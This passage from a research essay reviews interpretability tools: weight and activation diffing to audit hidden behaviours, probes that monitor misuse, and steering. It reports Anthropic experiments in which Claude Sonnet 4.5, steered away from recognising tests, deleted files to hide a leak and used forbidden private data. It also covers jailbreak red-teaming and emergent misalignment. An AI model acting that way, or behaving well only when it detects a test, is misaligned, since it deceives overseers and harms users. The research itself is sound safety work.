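Conversely, giving the SimpleRL model about 5% of its tokens from the base model lowered its accuracy to the base model's level or below. Training had mostly reordered options that the base model already ranked highly. Where the DAPO model's first choice differed from the base model's, it was still among the base model's top three over 80% of the time.

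In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern between a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 8 billion. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the notable disagreement, and these tended to come early. Planning-related words were about seven times as common among the tokens with the most disagreement as in the text overall. But the reasoning model was also much larger, so training may not explain the whole difference.

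These comparisons show where two models diverge, but not what kind of decision is involved. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a fuller version of the project that DeepMind's essay describes. They argue that crosscoders are designed to detect the wrong kind of change, because a model may have learned when to use a skill, a change that is hard to express as a set of features.

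One method uses a tiny sparse autoencoder to sort a reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking, then trains a steering vector in the base model for each category. The base model writes the solution, and whenever the two models predict different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to apply.

This recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model in four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, but only 11% in four distilled models, which had learned by imitating another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The 76% figure is good evidence for the first claim, but the 11% figure is weaker evidence for the second, since the steering vectors may be too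 crude to bring out skills that the base model does have. The Qwen Pilot Team's results also support the second claim, because supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at far more positions than reinforcement learning did. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) studies a distilled model more directly, by learning a sparse approximation of how its MLPs' computations changed.

### Reading the change in the weights

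The weights themselves also differ between versions, and comparing them requires no text at all. The size of the change is not very informative. In ten comparisons in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), it did not reliably predict how much the model's behaviour had changed. Its direction may be more useful. If ΔW is the change in one weight matrix, a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

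ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, vᵢ, and writes another, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports that the parts with the largest σᵢ correspond closely to newly learned behaviour.

The forum post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* applies this idea to AuditBench. Its method keeps only the first part of each change, adds it to the original model, and prompts the resulting model with 15 questions meant to elicit a confession. This should expose the hidden behaviour if the first part contains it and the later parts contain the training in concealment. An investigator based on GPT-5 then makes ten guesses about the behaviour from the answers. It succeeded on 85–98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18–38% of those trained on conversations.

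The higher figures roughly match or beat the best prompting tool in the original benchmark, but the investigator there was a much weaker model and had no access to the base model. The benchmark also suits the method because each model has one hidden behaviour and was fine-tuned with LoRA, which restricts every weight change to a small number of directions. On the older auditing game, whose model exploited 52 biases, the first part alone revealed nothing. With three parts, the investigator found three biases and began to suspect that reward models were involved.

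*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* presents the weight method alongside a black-box method, adversarial decoding, which did equally well on AuditBench. Adversarial decoding compares the two models' scores for each possible next token and exaggerates the difference, so that words the fine-tuned model would almost never choose appear in the output. It can also work without the original model, by using one with a safety prompt for comparison. Auditors need access to the scores, which a chat window does not provide, but they don't have to look inside either model.

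Exaggerating differences also has limits. *Diff Mining* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this technique could need so much amplification to reveal a very unlikely word that the text stopped making sense.

### From narrow fine-tuning to full-scale training

Most of these successes involve a model trained briefly on one subject. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues suspect that this is why subtracting activations works so well. The training examples all share a subject, so the model may learn to represent it all the time, even on unrelated text. When the researchers removed the average activation difference from three models, all three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

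The traces faded when the researchers mixed in other data. With equal amounts of fine-tuning data and ordinary web text, the agents no longer reliably identified even the general subject. The mixing also weakened the planted belief in some models, but in others the belief largely remained. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The 91% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents would do on a commercial model, whose developers train it on many kinds of data at once.

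Crosscoders have an advantage here because Minder and colleagues used them to find meaningful features in a model with ordinary chat training. The comparisons of reasoning models also involved realistic training. But nobody had a list of everything that training had changed in these models, so the researchers could not tell what they had missed. Wang and colleagues warn that longer training might change a model's activations so much that a sparse autoencoder made for the earlier version no longer fits. They suggest crosscoders as a possible alternative.

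It is also unclear which method to try first. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026) noted that nobody had yet compared the weight-based and activation-based methods directly. In a convincing test, researchers would plant a behaviour among thousands of intended changes during the full training of a large model, then give auditors both versions without telling them what to look for.

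## Detecting concepts with sparse features or simple probes

Developers who monitor a model in use often know exactly what they want to detect, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, whereas auditors who compare two versions of a model may not know what they will find. The developers can train an ordinary probe to detect it or build a classifier from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Interpretability researchers had good reasons to expect the SAE features to work better.

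### Why interpretable features should have helped

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation x by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples, and the probe flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A sparse SAE probe works in the same way but uses only the strengths f of k features from the dictionary:

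score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ + c

A linear probe typically has thousands of weights, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If all the harmless examples are questions and all the harmful ones are commands, it may learn to detect question marks. A probe restricted to a few SAE features, such as ones for violence and danger, is less likely to make this mistake. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore predicted that SAE probes would be more accurate on unfamiliar data. Monitors need to handle such data because attackers keep inventing new kinds of prompts.

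### DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported that the prediction had failed. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Google's Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, some containing jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

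The researchers measured how often a probe gave a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the linear probe scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes with more features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but, contrary to the team's prediction, lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

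Part of the problem was that the autoencoder had lost information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The features may also have been poorly suited to the task, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

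The linear probe was also nearly perfect, so the SAE could hardly have outperformed it. A fairer test of the prediction would use tasks on which ordinary probes do poorly.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a choice of five ordinary kinds of classifier would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on new examples.

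With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve average performance when examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than a linear probe.

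One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, and it did not activate on the French phrase. A monitor's designer would have had no warning of this from a label such as "mentions of living rooms".

An earlier Anthropic study found that SAE probes had a slight advantage when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in a prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, and the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. In their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly finding promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they tried hard to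 find a strong alternative.

The two studies agree, but they are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

### Personal information in Japanese and English

The interpretability company Goodfire found a case where SAE probes did have the predicted advantage. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that detects names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The filter had to work on real messages, but the researchers trained it on invented ones to protect customers' privacy. The SAE probes lost less accuracy in the switch to real messages than any other probes, and Rakuten deployed them.

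However, a small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task found as many items as the SAE probes when the test required exact boundaries, and more when partial matches counted. The SAE probes also had no advantage over ordinary probes in a separate comparison on English-only text. Goodfire suggests that its results may differ from earlier ones because of its smaller dictionary, the Japanese text, the large difference between invented and real messages, or the need to classify individual tokens.

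Goodfire also reports that its probe cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting language models that performed about as well. Ordinary probes offer the same saving, because most of it comes from reading a small model's activations instead of prompting a large one. The case for using SAE features in particular still depends on one company's study of its own product.

### Probes in commercial use

Google and Anthropic have both adopted probes to detect misuse. A probe takes very little extra computation when it reads activations that the monitored model already computes. Anthropic's researchers calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

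In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Ordinary linear probes averaged the score over all the tokens in a prompt, so a large amount of harmless text could hide an attack. In a hypothetical prompt where 200 tokens of an attack score +10 each and a million tokens of harmless code around them score −1 each, the average is about −0.998, almost the same as for harmless code alone. In tests, the linear probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts.

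The probe they selected for further tests is more complicated. It passes each activation through a small neural network, calculates a weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and uses the highest result, so even a short attack can raise the score. The table compares it with the linear probe and with two Gemini models prompted to act as monitors.

| Monitor | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks disguised by another model missed | Weighted error |
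|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

The weighted error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are rare. If 100 out of a million requests were attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them at the rates for short prompts, but it would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Refusing every flagged request would therefore affect far more legitimate users than attackers.

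Developers can avoid this by using the probe only to decide which requests need a closer look. When Kramár and colleagues passed the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the difference in error is uncertain, but the saving is clear. The team's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

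*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system from Anthropic, although its probe is linear. The probe detects conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reads every layer of the model and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. The system sends exchanges that the probe flags to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

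In a month-long shadow deployment, which ran alongside the existing safeguards on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the refusal rate was 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system. People paid to attack the new system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all the test questions.

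The probe almost matched the Haiku classifier in a separate test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. The two tended to make different mistakes, so they worked better together than either alone. Anthropic argues that internal representations are harder for attackers to manipulate than a model's output. Google's results only partly support this. Its selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but when another model had rewritten the attack as a story, the probe missed twice as many as Flash.

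In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also introducing probes to flag cyber misuse as Claude writes its answers. The company acknowledged that the probes would cause some difficulty for legitimate security researchers.

These are valuable safety tools, but they are weak evidence for the benefits of reverse engineering. Developers can train a probe to detect cyberattacks from labelled examples without understanding how the model represents them. Marks would not count a probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it has found. Anthropic, however, describes its probes as building on its interpretability research.

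### Recognising a name

SAEs have worked better when researchers do not yet know which concept to look for. Nanda concludes that SAEs are powerful for discovery, but that researchers with a clear target are better off building a dataset for it. One of Nanda's main examples is the finding that language models represent whether they recognise a name.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each SAE feature, they then calculated a separation score:

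s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

They wanted a feature that worked for every kind of name, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four categories. For example, a feature with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would rank below one that scored 0.6 in every category. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names.

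The best features generalized beyond individual names. In the smaller model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and the film title *12 Angry Men*, while another was active on "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*. The features for unknown names were also more active on songs released after the models' training.

The researchers then changed the features' strength to test whether the model used them. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature in the chat version of the smaller model, it refused almost every question, including one about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in larger models. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which suggests how the feature interferes with recalling facts.

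This helps explain why models make things up, and it would be hard to learn from a classifier's accuracy alone. But the discovery was less open-ended than Nanda's description suggests. Ferrando and colleagues had to divide the names into known and unknown before they could find the features, and they could have trained a probe on the same labels. A developer who wanted to warn users about unfamiliar names would probably start with a probe.

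In DeepMind's own failed test, an SAE helped reveal a simple flaw in the training data. While checking which SAE features best separated harmful from harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed one for question marks. Only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so the researchers corrected the data before they compared the probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the linear probe's excellent score.

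Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same thing without an SAE, by running a linear probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and checking where it scored highest. So SAEs can make such problems easier to notice, but they are not the only way to find them. Similarly, in audits, SAEs helped to find one hidden goal but added little in AuditBench.

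### Why reconstruction error was a poor guide

Like most SAE researchers, DeepMind's team had measured its progress by reconstruction error. This measure gives more weight to whatever contributes more to the activations, which may not be what a safety team cares about.

If the activations have a total variance of 100 and harmful intent accounts for 0.5 of it, one dictionary could have an error of 20 but preserve harmful intent, while another has an error of 15 but loses it completely. The second dictionary has the lower error, but a monitor built on it could not detect harmful intent.

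Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately, but any improvement in detecting concepts was too small to distinguish from chance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks researchers care about.

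Measuring how easy the features are to label does not solve the problem either. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary dictionary in which a few meaningless features reconstruct the activations entirely by themselves, while a much larger number of features each detect one pair of words. The average feature would be very easy to explain, but the dictionary would reveal almost nothing about the model. They therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

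### What a failed classifier can still explain

Marks thinks DeepMind's test is weaker evidence about SAEs than it seems. Even a perfect SAE dictionary might not produce better classifiers, Marks argues, because there was never a strong reason to think that relying on fewer concepts would help on unfamiliar data. Marks therefore counts the result more against interpretability's usefulness for this task than against SAEs in particular.

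Another commenter on the DeepMind post points out that a model's own concept of "harmful" may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. A linear probe learns to match the labels. An SAE feature might instead match the model's concept, which would make it a worse classifier but a better predictor of the model's behaviour. The commenter suggests testing this by using SAE probes to predict, for example, whether the model will refuse a request.

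A member of DeepMind's team replied that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs, though a small one would have been acceptable. That argument seems right for monitoring, but it doesn't settle whether SAEs help people understand models. The team had also based its decision to reduce SAE work on several other failed applications and on known defects such as missing features.

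Marks sees a more promising use in cases where nobody has the data to train a suitable probe. In earlier work, Marks and others studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They read the labels of its SAE features and disabled those related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks the approach could help where there are no such words to delete, such as in telling whether a model's answer is the one it represents as true or the one it predicts its user will believe. Another participant doubts that such cases will be common, since developers willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put the same work into creating the missing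 data.

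## Steering a model through its activations

Steering shifts a model's activations along a direction of the kind a probe reads. This changes the model's behaviour without retraining it or adding instructions to its prompt. In 2025 Anthropic used steering to find out whether a commercial model behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested.

### Making and adding a contrast vector

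The simplest steering vector is a contrast vector. Researchers run a model on two sets of texts that differ in one respect, average the activations at one layer for each set, and subtract:

v = (average activation on set A) − (average activation on set B)

As the model writes, they change its activations at that layer:

h → h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards set A, a negative α towards set B, and the size of α determines how strongly.

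Suppose each activation has three numbers. Two prompts that mention a test produce (4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 2), which average to (3, 2, 2). Two ordinary prompts produce (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which average to (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the contrast vector, (2, 0, 1). The middle number varied for unrelated reasons, and averaging cancelled this out. Using only the first prompt in each set would have given (3, −2, 1), where the −2 is accidental. Researchers who use only one pair need two prompts that are as alike as possible in other respects.

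Suppose a new prompt produces h = (2.5, 1, 1.5). With α = −1 this becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5), which is closer to the ordinary prompts. With α = −5 it becomes (−7.5, 1, −3.5), which is unlike anything the later layers received in training, and models steered this hard often write nonsense. If the later layers also use the third number to detect computer code, they will get that wrong too.

The damage can begin well before that point. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. Raj looked for the most effective strength that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, then tested the same setting on new questions. Only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within a limit of one percentage point, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points. Chance probably explains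 part of the 37.5% figure, since each benchmark had at most 1,500 new questions. But some settings that stayed within the limits damaged abilities the benchmarks did not cover.

### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to do something unethical. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% it wrote that the scenario looked like a test.

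To find out whether this recognition explained the good behaviour, the researchers collected 14 vectors that might represent it: ten SAE features and four contrast vectors. Four of the SAE features, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on tests of misalignment as training went on. Each contrast vector came from a single pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token, and repeated the tests.

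| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested | Misbehaviour, Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5 | Misbehaviour, Sonnet 4.5 with a vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | over 80% | about 11% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | over 40% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | not given | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked for a company and had been leaking the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to expose the leak, but during a maintenance period the model could delete the files without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them. When the researchers subtracted a vector for being tested from its activations, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's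 behaviour even when it does not write about it.

The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations with an automated auditor. When they suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, the model trained a system on private user data marked "do not use", while writing that this broke the rules. Most of the new misbehaviour was going along with harmful instructions, and the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

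The 8–9% figure is the highest result from 14 vectors, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to produce visible effects. It is good evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Even the most effective vectors did not make the model worse than Sonnet 4, so Anthropic concluded that training had also improved it in other ways. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to the same steering.

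Nanda reports that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it. In the longer conversations, Anthropic singled out one SAE feature and one contrast vector for increasing several kinds of bad behaviour, so the SAE was at least competitive there. But anyone with access to the model can make a contrast vector by running two prompts, whereas an SAE takes a lot of training.

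### Whether the vector carried misalignment

The vectors might have represented more than the model's recognition of tests. If one of them also contained a direction for ethical behaviour, subtracting it would have removed that direction along with the recognition, and the model might have misbehaved even though it would never have done so without the subtraction.

Anthropic had several reasons to think this unlikely. Its pairs of prompts did not refer to good or bad behaviour, and the texts that activated the SAE features did not seem to be about ethics. Subtracting ten random SAE features produced no misaligned actions, so steering of that size does not always make the model misbehave. That control was weaker for the contrast vectors, because the researchers matched the size of the random features to the other SAE features and not to the contrast vectors.

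They also looked for the effect without steering. For each of the 100 prompts, they sampled ten answers from the earlier version of the model and measured the four features that had grown during training. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features were slightly better than chance at predicting which ones were misaligned. This supports the idea that recognition restrains misbehaviour naturally, but the features explained only a small part of the variation. Anthropic says it cannot definitively rule out the mixed-vector explanation. Nanda also doubts that explanation but considers it important to check.

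Steering vectors can carry misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that vectors taken from models trained on insecure data made ordinary models misaligned, and more so than training on that data did. Vectors from models trained on secure data had no comparable effect. How researchers build a vector therefore matters, and Anthropic's neutral prompts were a sensible precaution.

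A cleaner test would use a model that shows in a harmless way that it recognizes an evaluation, so that researchers could not confuse recognition with misalignment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to write a particular marker in response to evaluation. Steering vectors changed how often the marker appeared, but prompts worked better. A line in the prompt saying the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. It is unclear whether this would work on a model like Sonnet 4.5, which might treat such a line as another sign of a test.

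### Persona vectors and the assistant direction

Chen and colleagues used contrast vectors for character traits in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that their method automatically extracts a "persona vector" from just a written description of a trait. Developers can measure activations along this vector to see whether the trait is getting stronger, or subtract it to suppress the trait.

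Suppressing a trait after training may only partly repair a model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. They then steered it with an honesty vector from the original model. Two ways of applying the vector lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, so even the better one left about half of the misaligned answers. On a separate honesty test, however, the steered model scored higher than the original model. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless examples reduced a misalignment score from about 71 to 41, a larger drop than steering achieved.

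Christina Lu's open-ended project on the "Assistant" character led to a more selective kind of steering. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and also in their usual character. They subtracted the average activation for the roles from the average for the usual character. Pushing the models along the resulting direction made them more resistant to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character. Pushing two of the models far in the opposite direction made them write mystical, theatrical prose.

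A constant push affects every answer, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore used activation capping, which acts only when the model has drifted too far from its usual character:

h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, h · v measures how "Assistant-like" the activation h is, and τ is the lowest value allowed for h · v. If τ is 2 and h · v is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5v to h, which raises h · v to 2. If h · v is already 3, h stays the same.

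Capping several layers of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers to these jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a much better trade-off than one might expect from Raj's results, although the researchers had used these same tests to choose the best of many settings. Many attacks still worked, because the jailbreaks had originally succeeded 65–89% of the time. A 60% reduction from an 80% success rate, for example, leaves 32%.

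Capping might also protect people who never attempt a jailbreak. The models drifted from their usual character when simulated users were emotionally distressed or pressed them about their own nature, but stayed close to it during programming. In one long conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. The protection may not extend to every language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that limits set in English do not transfer to other languages.

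### Steering what a model learns

Suppressing a trait after training leaves it in the weights. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventive steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. To see why this can work, suppose a model would fit some bad training examples best if its activations measured 3 along a "malice" direction, and they normally measure 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce the 3. If researchers add the 3 themselves, training puts little pressure on the weights to change, and the measurement returns to about 0 when the researchers stop adding it.

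Inoculation prompting tries to do the same thing by asking for the unwanted trait in the prompt during training. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), such interventions also make it harder for the model to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, which is a drawback if developers want the model to learn it.

Casademunt and Juang's method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes an unwanted concept from the activations instead of adding it. For a single direction v, the formula is:

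h → h − ((h · v) / (v · v)) v

In the earlier example, where h = (2.5, 1, 1.5) and v = (2, 0, 1), this subtracts 1.3v and leaves (−0.1, 1, 0.2), which has no component along v. The model cannot use the concept during training, so it has to fit the data another way. Nanda reports that removing a concept like this can prevent emergent misalignment.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) relies more directly on sparse autoencoders. Developers must first train a model that becomes misaligned, find the SAE features that changed, and use steering to identify which of them cause or repair the misalignment. They then repeat the training with a penalty on the features they identified. The method borrows much of the search that led OpenAI to the "toxic persona" feature, including its 44 test prompts.

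Stopping training early may be enough to prevent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined seven training runs in which models learned to write insecure code and became misaligned. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding skill before the misalignment appeared, although one had learned only 75%. Early stopping requires no access to activations, but developers need a test that detects the misalignment when it begins. Methods that use a model's internals would be most useful where such a test is missing or the misalignment appears early.

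### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

The best-known comparison of steering methods is also unfavourable to SAEs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to make two small Gemma 2 models work 500 different concepts into their answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer from 0 to 2 points for including the concept (c), following the request (r) and writing fluently (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

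score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

An answer with 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the other measures scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any measure scores 0. A method therefore earns no points for inserting the concept into gibberish.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
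| ReFT-r1 (a steering direction learned from examples) | 0.543 |
| Contrast vector | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels may partly explain the SAE's low score. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by labelling features with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAE steering scored close to LoRA but still below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. The comparison favoured SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts for which they had found a well-matched feature, whereas *AxBench* set the concepts in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for controlling a product.

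*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) improves steering by imitating what a prompt does inside the model. A prompt affects some tokens much more than others, so the method adjusts the steering strength at each token. It compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*, but prompting still worked better for complicated instructions.

Prompting stayed ahead in a broader test in October 2026. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured side effects on language, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety. Some steering methods, including one version of the token-by-token method, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, but all of these had more side effects. The side effects tended to be worse with prompts in languages other than English.

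These benchmarks mostly test things a user could ask for, and developers train chatbots to follow requests. Keeping a model from recognizing tests is a different problem, because the model can read an instruction to ignore its suspicions, while a change to its activations adds nothing to the text. Realistic test data would also solve this problem, but Nanda notes that models can detect text written by other models, which rules out most inexpensive ways of producing such data. Nanda could not think of a method likely to beat steering for this purpose.

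### Control without explanation

Nanda says the Sonnet 4.5 work uses a model's internals but is not interpretability, since the researchers mainly used the vector to control the model. They had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it. On this view, the case shows how much people can do without reverse engineering a model.

Nanda also thinks interpretability researchers were the best people to do it, because they had practice working with activations. Defenders of the long programme can count that experience as a spinoff, but it is a fairly weak argument for aiming at complete explanations, because researchers could learn the same skills by building probes and steering vectors for practical problems.

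Ambitious interpretability research deserves more credit for the work around the steering vector than for the vector itself. SAE features showed that representations related to tests had grown during training, and they provided some of the evidence that the effect was not just hidden misalignment. But the model openly mentioned tests in most of its answers, so researchers could have suspected the problem without an SAE.

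Steering also did not establish why Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests. It might have been trying to pass them, or signs of a test might have reminded it of its ethical principles. Subtracting the vector could produce the same misbehaviour in both cases, although a developer would respond very differently to each. Anthropic points out that its results could arise without strategic deception, and suggests that tracing circuits could help explain the mechanism.

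## Where the tools came from

Anthropic's interpretability team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, but other researchers had been steering neural networks for years, and few of them were trying to explain a whole network. A tool counts in favour of ambitious reverse engineering only if people would otherwise have got it later or not at all.

### What a family tree can show

The best evidence on whether a tool needed the programme is independent rediscovery. If people outside the programme, who don't rely on its results, invent the same tool at about the same time, the tool did not need the programme. The lack of a second inventor is much weaker evidence that it did, because once a method is public, people use it instead of inventing it again. Dates alone are not enough to decide the question. An old paper may contain the idea behind a tool even though nobody was about to build one, and the eventual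 inventors may never have read it. A tool that came from a reverse-engineering team might also have come from another team a year later.

Rediscoveries are common in interpretability, and critics have often complained about them. In 2023 the natural language processing (NLP) researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how two communities came to study the same models. NLP researchers were examining the internals of language models by 2016. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish work on circuits in image models from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an answer. The approach was new in computer vision, but when Olah's colleagues turned to language in 2021, they entered a field that already had similar goals and methods. Many newcomers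 who followed them did not know this.

*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) records the reply that detailed, mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into models. That may justify the explanations, but it is not a reason to credit the programme with the tools. If a community reinvents a method that others already use, the method would have existed without that community.

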